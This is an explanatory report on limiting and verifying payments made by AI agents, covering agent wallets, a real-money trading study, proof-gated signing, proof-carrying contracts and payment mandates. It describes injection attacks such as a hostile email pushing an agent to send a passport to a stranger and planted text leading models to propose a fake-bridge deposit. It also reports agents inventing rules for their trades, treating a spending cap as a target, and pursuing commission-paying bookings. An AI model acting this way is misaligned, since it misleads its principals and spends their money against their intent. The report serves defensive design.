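A provider is probably better for sanctions screening, since it can use a current commercial database and keep the results private. A contract is better for the fixed caps, because outsiders can inspect it and a fault at the provider can't disable them. The company can use both, so the contract's limits still hold if the provider approves a request by mistake. But if the contract required the provider's signature, an outage at the provider would stop every payment.

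### Agent wallets from Coinbase and Cloudflare

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, users can cap the amount an agent spends in one session and the size of each transaction. A session cap limits total spending only if the agent can't start new sessions. Otherwise the agent can spend up to the cap, start another session and spend the same amount again.

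The Paypers reports that the wallets keep private keys in TEEs, separate from the model's prompts. Coinbase had already used this arrangement in its developer wallets. *CDP Wallet Policies* (Starr, Dalal and Jayakumaran, 2025) describes rules on recipients, amounts, contract calls and message signing, all enforced inside a TEE. It cites AIXBT, a trading bot that lost more than 55 ether in March 2025 after an attacker got into its dashboard. The bot's wallet could send money to any address. A list of approved recipients could have prevented the loss if the attacker couldn't edit the list from the same dashboard.

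Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* states that developers manage these policies through a programming interface, and that the policies apply even if someone steals a developer's credentials. Both can be true only if the credential for requesting payments can't also change the policies. The company should test whether it can.

Cloudflare, which runs servers that deliver and protect websites, announced a similar product in summer 2026. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, by Papper, describes an Account Wallet for a person or organisation and Virtual Wallets for its agents. The owner can give each Virtual Wallet an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. A company could, for example, budget $100 a week for each employee's AI use. Anyone who needs more can ask an authorised person to raise the limit or make a one-time top-up.

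These controls closely match three of the rules in the supplier example, but Fortune (2026) describes them as optional. Papper doesn't say whether the weekly budget resets on a fixed day or uses a rolling window. Agents use Virtual Wallets through API keys, which suggests that Cloudflare's servers will enforce the limits rather than a smart contract. In August 2026, customers could reserve a wallet name but could not yet fund a wallet or make payments.

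InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* argues that the three controls form a budget, not a policy, because they can't express relationships between payments. For example, they can't require approval for the first purchase from a new merchant, or stop an agent from paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. The allowance depends on earlier payments only through their total. InfoQ also asks whether payments made at the same moment could together exceed the allowance, as in the earlier example of agents sharing a weekly cap. Cloudflare has not published how its allowance handles this.

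The company also has to decide how much of the payment process to delegate. Algithami distinguishes five patterns, which in the supplier example might look like this:

- **Read-only analytics:** the agent reads invoices and balances but can't prepare payments.
- **Simulation and intent generation:** the agent drafts and tests a payment, and an employee signs it.
- **Delegated execution:** the agent pays suppliers within permissions that the wallet enforces.
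- **Autonomous signing:** the agent controls a signing key and needs no one's approval.
- **Multi-agent workflows:** one agent checks the goods, another approves the invoice and a third pays.

The session key fits the third pattern. The fourth pattern isn't necessarily unlimited, since the key could belong to a wallet with strict rules. Before issuing a session key, a company new to agent payments could start with the second pattern and compare the agent's drafts with what its employees sign.

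### Agents trading with real money

The largest published test of such limits with real money comes from the trading platform DX Terminal Pro. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the group that ran the platform, reports on 3,505 agents that traded for 21 days with ether supplied by users. Each agent had its own vault, a smart contract that held its user's money, and all used the same Qwen model. They traded 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly for speculation. The system called the model 7.5 million times and produced about 300,000 on-chain actions and $20 million in trading volume.

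Users could set preferences and write strategies, but they couldn't choose individual trades. The contract gave the agent's side an "operator" role that could submit token swaps on the exchange Uniswap. The operator couldn't withdraw money, change the settings or strategies, transfer ownership or call other contracts. A hijacked agent therefore couldn't directly send a user's ether to a stranger.

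Software outside the blockchain checked each trade before submission. It rejected malformed instructions, invalid tokens, trades larger than the balance, excessive positions, impossible values and prices outside the user's tolerance. Users could set the maximum trade anywhere from 5% to 100% of their funds, so some may have chosen a setting that hardly limited the agent.

The paper reports that 99.9% of valid submitted transactions settled. This figure covers only instructions that the software could read, that passed every policy check and that the system then submitted. The operators counted malformed and rejected instructions separately, so the figure doesn't show how often the model proposed trades that would have broken a limit. If the model had proposed 1,000 trades and the software had rejected 400, the settlement rate for the other 600 could still have been 99.9%. The paper's main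 text gives no production total for rejections, and outsiders can't count them on the blockchain because rejected trades never reached it.

A trade could settle and still lose money. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, or about $460,000 on $20 million of trading. An agent that swapped its whole balance 30 times would lose half of it to fees even if prices never moved. The ban on withdrawals prevented one kind of loss, but agents could still waste money on permitted trades. Of the groups of active users that Barton and colleagues report, the most successful was the 87 owners who used the structured settings and never the chat, and only 41% of them ended with a profit.

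In tests before the launch, some agents read the prompt's limit of "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept trading to reach it, paying fees each time. In other tests, the model cited rules it had invented in 57% of its decisions to sell. The share fell to 3% after the developers removed rule-like wording and told the model not to treat earlier decisions as precedents. Even with the new prompt, the fixed limits on trade size and price were enforced outside the model.

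The study doesn't compare these vaults with vaults that had weaker limits, and it reports no deliberate attempt to hijack the agents. Its evidence for containment is therefore mainly the design of the operator role, not a measured reduction in theft. The study also shows how limits set separately for each vault can fail to prevent collective behaviour. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. The agents didn't communicate, but they used the same model and market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular in that data.

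## Checking the outcome of a transaction

A session key's permissions limit what an agent can request, but the result of a request can also depend on contracts that other people control. Suppose the company holds some ether and lets the agent sell it for stablecoins on an approved exchange contract before paying a supplier. The agent asks to sell 4 ether, worth $10,000. The key permits the function, the exchange and the amount, so the wallet makes the call. If the exchange sends back only $6,000, the company loses $4,000 even though the call was permitted.

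The company could simulate the sale by running it on a copy of the blockchain's current state. But the real sale runs later, when other transactions may have changed that state. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this difference "state drift". Another trader may notice the pending sale and trade ahead of it, which worsens the agent's price. The exchange's administrator may replace its code. The owner of a token may raise the fee that its contract deducts from each transfer. In each case the result is harmful even though the simulation was accurate when it ran.

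Saltzer and Schroeder warned long ago against relying on the saved result of an earlier check. *TxT* (2023) describes how test results for Ethereum transactions become invalid when the blockchain's state changes. *WalletProbe* (2025) found this weakness in all ten browser wallet extensions that offered simulations. Each extension simulated one transaction by itself, so an earlier transaction in the same block could make the real result differ from the simulated one.

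Exchanges already let a trader set a minimum amount to receive, and the trade reverts if it returns less. But whoever writes the transaction chooses the minimum, so a misled agent can set it to zero. The minimum also protects only one asset in one trade. Proof-Gated Signing, which Ghosh published in September 2026, sets limits for the whole wallet, and the agent does not choose them.

### From simulation to post-conditions

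In Ghosh's system, a guard program holds the signing key, and the agent can only propose transactions. The guard relies on post-conditions, which are checks that run after an action but before it becomes final. It handles each proposal in six steps.

1. **Simulate.** The guard runs the proposal on a local copy of the blockchain and then undoes it.
2. **Extract the effects.** It records how the wallet's balances changed, what approved recipients received, who can now withdraw the wallet's tokens, and who owns the contracts that belonged to the wallet.
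3. **Apply fixed rules.** It refuses the proposal if money would go to an unapproved personal account, if an untrusted party would keep permission to withdraw tokens, if one of the wallet's contracts would change owner, or if a token without a known price would move.
4. **Prove the value policy.** A solver searches for prices, within 0.5% of the oracle's, at which the loss would be too large. If it finds any, the guard refuses and gives them to the agent as the reason.
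5. **Compile post-conditions.** The guard limits the real outcome. The wallet may spend no more than it did in the simulation and must receive at least 99% of what it received there. The solver then checks that every outcome within these limits satisfies the policy. If some outcome doesn't, the guard removes the 1% tolerance and tries again, and it refuses the proposal if that fails too.
6. **Execute or revert.** The guard signs the transaction together with its post-conditions. The wallet runs the calls, measures the results and reverts everything if any post-condition fails.

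The value policy has to distinguish payments from losses. For each asset *a*, Δₐ is the change in the wallet's balance, πₐ is the amount credited as payments to approved recipients, and pₐ is the price. The unexplained loss is

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ.

An $1,800 payment to an approved supplier lowers the balance by $1,800 and earns a credit of $1,800, so L is zero. Let V be the value that leaves the wallet other than as credited payments, and W the session's losses so far. The policy requires

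L ≤ sV + f and W + L ≤ W_max.

In Ghosh's tests, s was 3%, f was $25 and W_max was $5,000.

Suppose the simulated sale of $10,000 in ether returns $9,900 in stablecoins. With the 1% tolerance, the real sale must return at least $9,801. At the worst prices in the range, with ether 0.5% higher and the stablecoin 0.5% lower, that minimum return would mean a loss of about $298. The policy allows a loss of $326.50 at those prices, so the guard signs. If another trader then pushes the return down to $9,600, the sale reverts and the company pays only for gas.

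If the simulation had returned $9,850, the tolerance would have allowed a loss of about $347, which is too much. The guard would then sign only on the condition that the real sale return the full $9,850.

### The theorem and what it trusts

Ghosh's theorem covers every transaction that the wallet completes. Let *c* be the list of the lowest balance changes that the post-conditions accept. Suppose the solver has established that

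for all prices p in the range and all Δ ≥ c: L(Δ, p) ≤ sV(c, p) + f and W + L(Δ, p) ≤ W_max.

If the wallet then runs the transaction with its post-conditions and does not revert, the real balance changes satisfy the value policy at every price in the range. Each credited recipient has also received at least the credited amount, the checked withdrawal permissions are within their caps, and the wallet's contracts still have the same owners. This holds whatever happened on the blockchain between the simulation and the execution, because the wallet measures the balances before and after the calls within one transaction, and no other transaction can run in between.

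The company still has to trust five things:

- the guard's code and its sole control of the signing key;
- the wallet's code for running transactions with post-conditions;
- the token contracts, which must report balances truthfully;
- the oracle, whose price range must contain the true price;
- the policy, which must express what the company wants.

The guarantee doesn't cover assets that the guard can't price or track, such as NFTs. It also doesn't cover signed permits, which never pass through the wallet's transaction code, so the guard has to check those separately.

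### How the guard performed in tests

Ghosh tested the guard on 120 legitimate and 140 harmful scripted scenarios. The harmful ones were ten variations of each of 14 families of attack. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, an attacker gained money, money was destroyed, or a contract belonging to the wallet changed owner. For comparison, Ghosh tested a list of approved contracts, functions and recipients, and a version of the guard that simulated transactions but set no post-conditions.

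| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios passed | Drift scenarios prevented | Value lost to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0 of 50 | $12.18 million |
| Approved list | 71.4% | 83.3% | 10 of 50 | $558,000 |
| Simulation only | 57.9% | 97.5% | 0 of 50 | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% (131 of 140) | 97.5% (117 of 120) | 50 of 50 | $42,000 |

Ghosh, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the guard would handle other attacks. The guard prevented every attack in 13 families but only one of the ten attacks in the last. A second family with the same result as the last would have lowered the prevention rate to 88%.

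The contracts were also simpler than real ones. The exchanges used a basic pricing formula, the oracle's prices never changed, and everything ran on a local test blockchain. Ghosh didn't replay real attacks or measure how often real transactions drift. Rerunning the tests gave identical results, which shows only that the software is deterministic.

The drift scenarios are the best evidence for post-conditions, because the simulation-only guard applied the same policy and missed all 50. With post-conditions, 40 of these transactions reverted. The other ten went through normally, although the attacker could read the post-conditions and trade ahead of the agent within the limits they set. No such trade was profitable after the exchange's fees. In a larger market with lower fees, the 1% tolerance might make such trades profitable, so the company should treat the tolerance as a security setting.

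In one drift family, which is close to the supplier example, the agent pays an approved recipient in a token whose owner raises the transfer fee after the check. The wallet sends exactly the simulated amount, so its balance looks right, but the recipient gets only 10% to 70% of the payment. Without a post-condition on what the recipient receives, all ten of these attacks succeeded. The first version of the guard had a related flaw, because it credited the amount sent instead of the amount received. Ghosh added this family after an auditor the paper doesn't name found that flaw.

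In the nine failures, the agent lost money gradually over 20 to 30 trades with a dishonest exchange. Each trade lost about 1.8%, within the policy's 3% limit. The $5,000 session budget stopped the losses at between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with up to $10,800 without a guard. But like Coinbase's session cap, the budget caps total losses only if the agent can't start new sessions.

The budget can also block legitimate transactions, because ordinary trading fees count as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, and the budget blocked nine transactions in three of the sessions. The three legitimate scenarios that failed in the main test were trades of more than $100,000. They cost less than 3%, but their worst-case cost within the price range exceeded the limit.

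The median check took 0.16 seconds, and the post-conditions added a median of about 41,000 gas, or 46%, to small transactions. With ether at $2,500, Ghosh estimates the extra cost at $0.10 to $3.08, depending on the network's gas price. That is small relative to a $10,000 sale but large relative to a $5 payment. A plain stablecoin transfer to a fixed address also has few ways to turn out differently than expected, so the company would benefit mainly when its agent trades.

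Ghosh's policy doesn't need a solver, as the paper acknowledges. The worst case always occurs at one end of each price range, so ordinary code could check it. A solver would matter more for policies that link several assets, which the tests didn't include.

### An AI reviewer with a clean simulation

Ghosh also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model received the user's task and the decoded calls, and answered "allow" or "deny". In a second version, it also received the simulated effects. It stopped 58.3% of the attacks in each version, while the guard stopped 93.3% of the same attacks.

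The simulation helped the reviewer with some families of attacks and hurt it with others. With the simulation, the reviewer caught a fake exchange five times out of five instead of once, and it passed 98% of legitimate scenarios instead of 85%. In another family, an exchange's administrator replaced its code after the check. The reviewer approved two of these five attacks without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation had run before the replacement and found nothing wrong.

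That is a difference of only three scenarios, with one model and one prompt, which is too little to estimate how often the effect occurs. The explanation is plausible, though, and people who read a wallet's preview could make the same mistake. A company that gives simulations to a reviewer should at least state when each one ran and which of the contracts involved can still be changed.

The reviewer caught one risk that the guard's pre-signing check missed. Without the simulation, the reviewer refused all five large trades that had no minimum return, before any drift had occurred, but it also refused every harmless trade without a minimum.

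In 20 further runs, two Claude models operated the wallet themselves and ignored or declined most of the instructions planted in what they read. Both still proposed depositing money into a fake bridge, a contract that supposedly moves money to another blockchain. The guard blocked the deposit because money would have left the wallet and nothing would have come back. It would block deposits into a genuine bridge for the same reason, so the company would have to approve each genuine bridge.

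### Proving an action before it runs

An email that has reached the wrong person can't be reverted the way a wallet can revert a trade. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes a system in which the agent must prove, before each operation, that the operation can't break an agreed contract. These contracts are formal agreements about payments, bookings or documents, and they don't need a blockchain.

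A program called the Airlock runs the agent in isolation, holds the money and documents, and is the agent's only route to its tools. Each tool has a model, a formal description of everything that could happen when the agent uses it. For every call, the Airlock works out a statement that the agent must prove in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. If the proof is wrong, the call doesn't run.

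Let C(*s*) mean that state *s* complies with the contract, and let D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that a call with input *i*, starting from *s*, could pass through or end in *s*′. If the agent can see only *v*, it must prove that for every active state *s* that complies and would look like *v*:

- some *s*′ satisfies D(*i*, *s*, *s*′); and
- every *s*′ that satisfies D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) also satisfies C(*s*′).

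The second condition keeps the agent within the contract. Without the first, a model with no outcomes could be used to satisfy the second, because a claim about every possible outcome is automatically true when there are none.

In the supplier example, suppose the agent has spent $7,900 this week and wants to pay $1,800. Under the tool's model, fees can't exceed $50. Every possible outcome leaves the total at $9,750 or less, so the proof is simple arithmetic. If the agent couldn't see the weekly total, it would have to prove the claim for every total the contract allows, including $10,000, and no valid proof would exist.

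State drift affects this system too, because finding and checking a proof takes time. The Airlock therefore requires the proof to remain valid after a stated number of the Airlock's routine steps, such as checking the deadline. If the proof takes longer than that, the request expires and the agent has to start again with current information.

Requiring a proof also lets the parties use more complex rules. An ordinary policy engine has to work out for itself whether an action is allowed, so its rules must be simple enough for it to do so. The Airlock only checks a proof that someone else has found, which is usually much easier. A contract can therefore set a total budget without limiting each payment, and the agent can choose the amounts and order of the payments.

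Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no recorded rating yet, so no proof exists and the booking fails. The agent then requests a rating, but it is 5, which is too low. Later, the agent is misled by a hostile email and tries to send the passport to a stranger, which also fails. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the commission or the hostile email, because neither makes the required statement true.

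The Airlock also holds the agency's fee of 300 euros. When the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa has been granted, the Airlock pays the agency without further approval from the family. If the visa is refused, or 30 days pass without that proof, it refunds the family.

### When the proof applies to the real world

The Airlock's proofs concern its records, so Ciliberto and colleagues list the assumptions under which the guarantee protects real money and documents. The proof checker must be sound, the tool models must include everything the tools can do, the Airlock must run as specified, and its own routine steps must comply with the contract. Under these assumptions, the records comply with the contract at every moment, whatever the agent tries.

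Three more conditions connect the records to the world.

- **Isolation:** the agent can't affect anything that the contract protects except through the Airlock, as complete mediation requires.
- **Fidelity:** the records continue to describe the world correctly. If a hotel adds a charge above the recorded maximum, the Airlock's total can show 1,950 euros when the family has actually spent 2,100.
- **Adequacy:** a compliant record implies the protection that the parties want. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, could be satisfied by a useless trip.

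Isolation restricts what the agent can reach, but none of the conditions depends on what the agent intends, so the parties can reuse the same assessment when they change agents. The parties can't always prove fidelity themselves, because it often depends on a bank or a booking service keeping a promise. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties list each remaining assumption, name who is responsible for it, and agree what happens if it fails.

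The proof doesn't cover some judgments, such as the hotel ratings. These come from an AI model with a fixed prompt, and the contract treats the model's answer as final. The Airlock records the first answer so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. But a hotel could still write its description to win a high rating, and the agent could then correctly prove that the recorded rating is at least 7.

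The paper's repository contains machine-checked Lean proofs. These support the claim that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, but Ciliberto and colleagues haven't evaluated practical use. Nobody yet knows how often agents would find the proofs in time, or how often people would write contracts that express what they intend. An agent that never found a proof would commit no violations but also complete no tasks, so a useful test would have to count both.

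### Certificates of validity

With an Airlock, both parties must accept the same program as the gatekeeper. An action could instead carry a certificate of validity to whoever receives it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes translating a policy into algebra and attaching a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies the policy.

The translation gives each rule a value of zero if it is satisfied and a positive value if it isn't. "The recipient *r* is supplier A, B or C" becomes

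(r − A)²(r − B)²(r − C)²,

which is zero only when *r* equals one of the three addresses. "The amount is at most $2,000" contributes 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Adding the two gives zero exactly when the payment satisfies both rules. In general, multiplication expresses "or" and addition expresses "and".

The certificate contains the proof and identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the proof system's settings. A supplier could check it without trusting the agent, seeing the agent's private data or repeating the calculation. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a similar proof for each request. Each proof is tied to one action, context and policy, and comes with data that show whether it is fresh.

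Gabbay points out that a valid certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise, that the program that translated the policy had no errors, or that the proof system's settings were chosen properly. If the translation turned "at most $2,000" into "at most $20,000", a $15,000 payment would still get a valid certificate. The proposal includes no proving times, so the time needed to certify a realistic policy is unknown.

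### Zero-knowledge proofs and their source

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The company could use one to show a supplier that an order fits its remaining weekly budget while keeping the budget secret.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a working system for statements of this kind. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is at most $10 million without disclosing that it is for $7.35 million. The agent first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

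K = vG + rH.

Here *v* is the amount, *r* is a random number, and *G* and *H* are public values from a mathematical group. *K* doesn't reveal *v*, but the agent can't later claim that it committed to a different amount. The verifier computes cap·G − K, which is a commitment to the cap minus *v*. The agent then proves that both *v* and the cap minus *v* lie between zero and a fixed upper bound. If the order were over the cap, the cap minus *v* would be negative and the proof would fail.

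Proving one such range for a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds on a single virtual processor and produced a 608-byte proof, which took 1 millisecond to check. A limit check needs two ranges, which is still fast enough for most payments. Gopalakrishna measured these times on ordinary computers. Checking the proof in a smart contract would also cost gas.

Proving what a language model computed takes far more computing time. According to work that Gopalakrishna cites, proving one output from a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion, and proposes proving only that a repeated run produced sufficiently similar output. That narrower proof took 0.17 to 0.75 seconds to generate. Neither kind of proof would show that the model had made a good decision.

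The low-computation proof also has what Gopalakrishna calls a source-integrity gap. The proof does not show that the number sealed in the envelope came from the company's accounts. A hijacked agent with $200 left in its budget could seal $5,000 instead and correctly prove that $5,000 covers an $1,800 order.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can help close that gap. A TEE, the secure hardware described earlier, produces a signed statement containing a measurement, which is a hash of the program it has loaded. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. A match shows which program is running, but not whether that program works well.

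Gopalakrishna combines the two techniques so that nobody can swap one part for another. The attestation includes a hash of the sealed number, the rule and the request, and the zero-knowledge proof includes a hash of the attestation. Together, a valid attestation and proof would show that the number satisfies the rule and that an approved program sealed it.

So far, Gopalakrishna has tested the combination only with a mock attestation authority, whose secret anyone can derive. The tests show that the software accepts matching pairs and rejects mismatched ones, but they don't show that it is secure on real hardware. Gopalakrishna also reports no times for real attestation. The attestation would add several kilobytes to the 608-byte proof. Every update to the program would also change its measurement, and someone would have to approve the new measurement before payments could continue.

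The measurement also doesn't show what data the program received. Some TEEs have no network connection of their own and get their data through the surrounding computer, which could supply a false account balance. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from the accounts system that ends inside the TEE, so the surrounding computer can delay the data but not read or change it. The paper specifies this connection but does not test it.

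Even a proof with a trustworthy source can be out of date by the time the payment is made. Two agents that share a weekly spending cap could each attach a valid proof based on the same remaining budget and together exceed the cap, so the contract that releases the money still has to check the total when it pays.

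## Carrying signed limits between companies

So far, the company in the supplier example has paid in stablecoins from a contract it controls. Many suppliers prefer cards or bank transfers, and no smart contract can block those payments. Each order then has to carry the company's limits in a signed mandate, which authorises the agent to buy or pay within those limits. The supplier, the company's wallet provider and the payment network can each check the mandate and refuse the order.

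Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, works this way. AP2's documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires each company to check mandates with deterministic code, even if it uses an LLM for other parts of the sale.

### Who maintains AP2 and who uses it

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which let people sign in without a password. PPC Land dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. The FIDO Alliance says its payments working group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 as one starting point for a common standard. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents prove who they are. Google released the current version, 0.2, alongside the donation, adding payments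 that an agent can make while the user is away.

AP2 has prominent supporters but little visible use. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for a complete public deployment to test and found none, so they built their own. Google's sample agents use mock payment providers. AP2 may also end up as one of several protocols in use. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

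### Open and closed mandates

In AP2, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A separate Payment Mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the wallet provider, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

Each mandate can be open or closed. The user signs an open mandate to set limits for a purchase that the agent has not yet found. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one order within those limits. A user who is present can approve the closed mandates directly, without open ones.

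Suppose the company's office manager wants 12 toner cartridges from whichever approved supplier the agent chooses. The two open mandates could contain these terms:

| Open mandate | Term | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Line items | 12 cartridges, with one acceptable product code from each supplier |
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Suppliers A, B and C |
| Payment | Amount range | At most $2,000 |
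| Payment | Allowed payees | Suppliers A, B and C |
| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | One company card |
| Payment | Reference | The hash of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Both | Agent's key | The purchasing agent's public key |
| Both | Expiry | The end of the day |

Because the mandates name the agent's public key, a thief who copied them could not use them without the matching private key.

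### One purchase through every check

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. A screen with no LLM behind it, which AP2 calls the trusted surface, shows them to the manager. The manager approves them with a fingerprint, the software signs them, and the manager can leave.
2. The agent finds cartridges at supplier A for $150 each and assembles an order for $1,800. Supplier A signs the order, including the items and the price.
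3. The agent's software signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain the hash of supplier A's signed order, and each is also tied by a hash to its open mandate.
4. The wallet provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It verifies the signatures and confirms that the agent used the key named in the open mandate. It then compares the amount, the payee and the card with the manager's limits. If everything matches, it releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number. It may also send the mandates to the card network, which makes the same checks.
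5. Supplier A receives the payment token and both Checkout Mandates. It verifies the signatures, confirms that the hash matches its own order, and checks that the order contains exactly 12 acceptable cartridges and nothing else.
6. Supplier A's payment processor confirms that the payment token belongs to this order before charging it. The bank that issued the card can still decline the payment.
7. The processor and supplier A return signed receipts, which state whether they accepted the mandates.

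A $3,000 order would fail at the fourth step, before supplier A had anything to charge. Signed policies that only the supplier checks are weaker, because a supplier has little reason to refuse extra money. If supplier A raised its price after the agent had signed, the hash would no longer match, and the agent would need to sign again within the same limits.

The agent can also show each company only the parts of a mandate that company needs. Supplier A doesn't have to learn which other suppliers the buyer approved. It doesn't need to see the $2,000 limit, because that is in the Payment Mandate. Hiding the limit helps the buyer if the agent negotiates the price, though a supplier that processed its own payments might see it.

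AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets one company take several or all of these roles. If the agent's developer also ran the trusted surface and the wallet, the checks would still catch a hijacked agent, but they would not protect the company from a dishonest or careless developer.

### Fitting the company's standing limits into AP2

The toner order needed limits for only one purchase. The company's standing rules are harder to express, because AP2 has no weekly cap. Its budget constraint limits the total spent under one open mandate, and its recurrence constraint sets how often the agent may use that mandate.

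If the company signed a new mandate each week with a $10,000 budget, the agent could spend two budgets back to back, as with the fixed weeks described earlier. A single 30-day mandate with a $50,000 budget would be worse, because the agent could spend it all in a few days. It would also go against AP2's advice to make mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The mandates in the documentation's examples last one hour.

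No single supplier can keep the running total, so the wallet provider is the natural choice. If the agent could use the same mandate with two wallet providers, each might count only the payments it handled. The company can prevent this by allowing just one card.

The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the amount range in cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't state a unit for the budget, and its example is 1000.00. If the company wrote $10,000 as 1,000,000 cents and the wallet provider read the number as dollars, the agent would have a budget of a million dollars. The company should test a payment just above each limit before relying on the limits.

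AP2 has no constraint for sanctions either, although banks and payment companies generally have to screen for them. The company could define its own constraint. Any company that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat the check as failed, so an unfamiliar rule blocks the purchase instead of being ignored. The supplier or wallet provider can then ask the manager to approve the order directly.

These protections work only if somebody fills in the limits. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that one of the two sample shopping agents in version 0.2 creates mandates with no constraints, and that AP2's software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. That sample is for purchases that the user approves in person. A developer who reused it for unattended purchases would have valid signatures but no spending limit.

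### Card networks, x402 and virtual cards

Mastercard and Visa announced agent payment schemes of their own in April 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens. Visa Intelligent Commerce also uses payment tokens and lets cardholders set spending limits for an agent. In both schemes, the network or the card's issuer can decline a payment, and the merchant can refuse the order.

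Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with identity. An agent signs its requests to a merchant's website so that the merchant can tell it apart from other automated visitors. The merchant can turn away an agent it doesn't recognise, but recognising an agent doesn't show that a particular purchase is within the agent's limits.

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2, and has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. Google describes it as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorised. Louck and colleagues classify it as a record for settling disputes, because it proves afterwards what the user authorised but doesn't stop a payment. It could help prevent a payment only if somebody checked the record before releasing the money.

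The networks may not stay separate for long. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are trying to make their systems work together.

x402, the protocol for buying web services with stablecoins, gives the seller no way to check the buyer's limits. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, describe the exchange. The agent requests a paid resource, and the seller's server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request. The seller can refuse a payment that is invalid or too small, but it has no information about the company's weekly budget.

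The buyer's wallet therefore has to enforce the limits. In the usual form of x402, the agent signs a message that allows the transfer of an exact amount, so the wallet's rules must cover signed messages as well as transactions. A company could also combine the two protocols, since AP2 includes a sample in which an agent uses mandates to make an x402 payment. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found early adoption of x402 at Coinbase but no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2.

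A virtual card with built-in limits needs no new protocol. The card's issuer creates a separate card number for the agent and can restrict it to certain merchants, amounts and dates. When the agent pays, the supplier sees an ordinary card, and the supplier's processor asks the issuer to approve the charge. The issuer declines any charge that breaks a limit.

Today, this is probably the easiest way for the company in the example to restrict recipients and enforce the $2,000 limit and the end date. If it gave the agent a card for each supplier, it would need one weekly limit across all three. It should also ask whether the issuer can hold suppliers to the approved amount, since the final charge can differ. As with a wallet, the agent must not have the login that changes the limits.

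| Method | Who can refuse a payment | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Wallet provider, card network, supplier, processor and card issuer | Amount, payee, budget and, at the supplier, the items |
| Mastercard and Visa agent schemes | Supplier, card network and card issuer | The agent's registration, its payment token and any limits set for it |
| x402 | The buyer's wallet before signing; the seller afterwards | The wallet can check the company's limits; the seller checks only that it gets the price |
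| Virtual card | Card issuer; the supplier can refuse the order | Amount, merchant, date and total, but usually not the items |

AP2 is the only one of these that requires the supplier to compare the items in the order with a list the user signed.

### Payments repeated or redirected

A valid mandate can cause harm if used twice or in the wrong place, even without an attacker. If the agent's software sends a payment for $1,800, receives no reply and tries again, the company could pay $3,600 for one order. Each payment would be under the $2,000 limit.

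Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied this problem in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), before version 0.2 appeared. They argued that AP2 did not require companies to reject a mandate on its second use, or to confirm at the moment of payment that it was meant for that merchant and task.

One proposal puts a verifier between the agent and the merchant. The signed mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope. The verifier recalculates this hash from the actual request and refuses the payment if the hashes differ. The mandate also contains a nonce, which the verifier records in a single step that two simultaneous requests can't both complete. It can delete old nonces because it also rejects mandates past a certain age.

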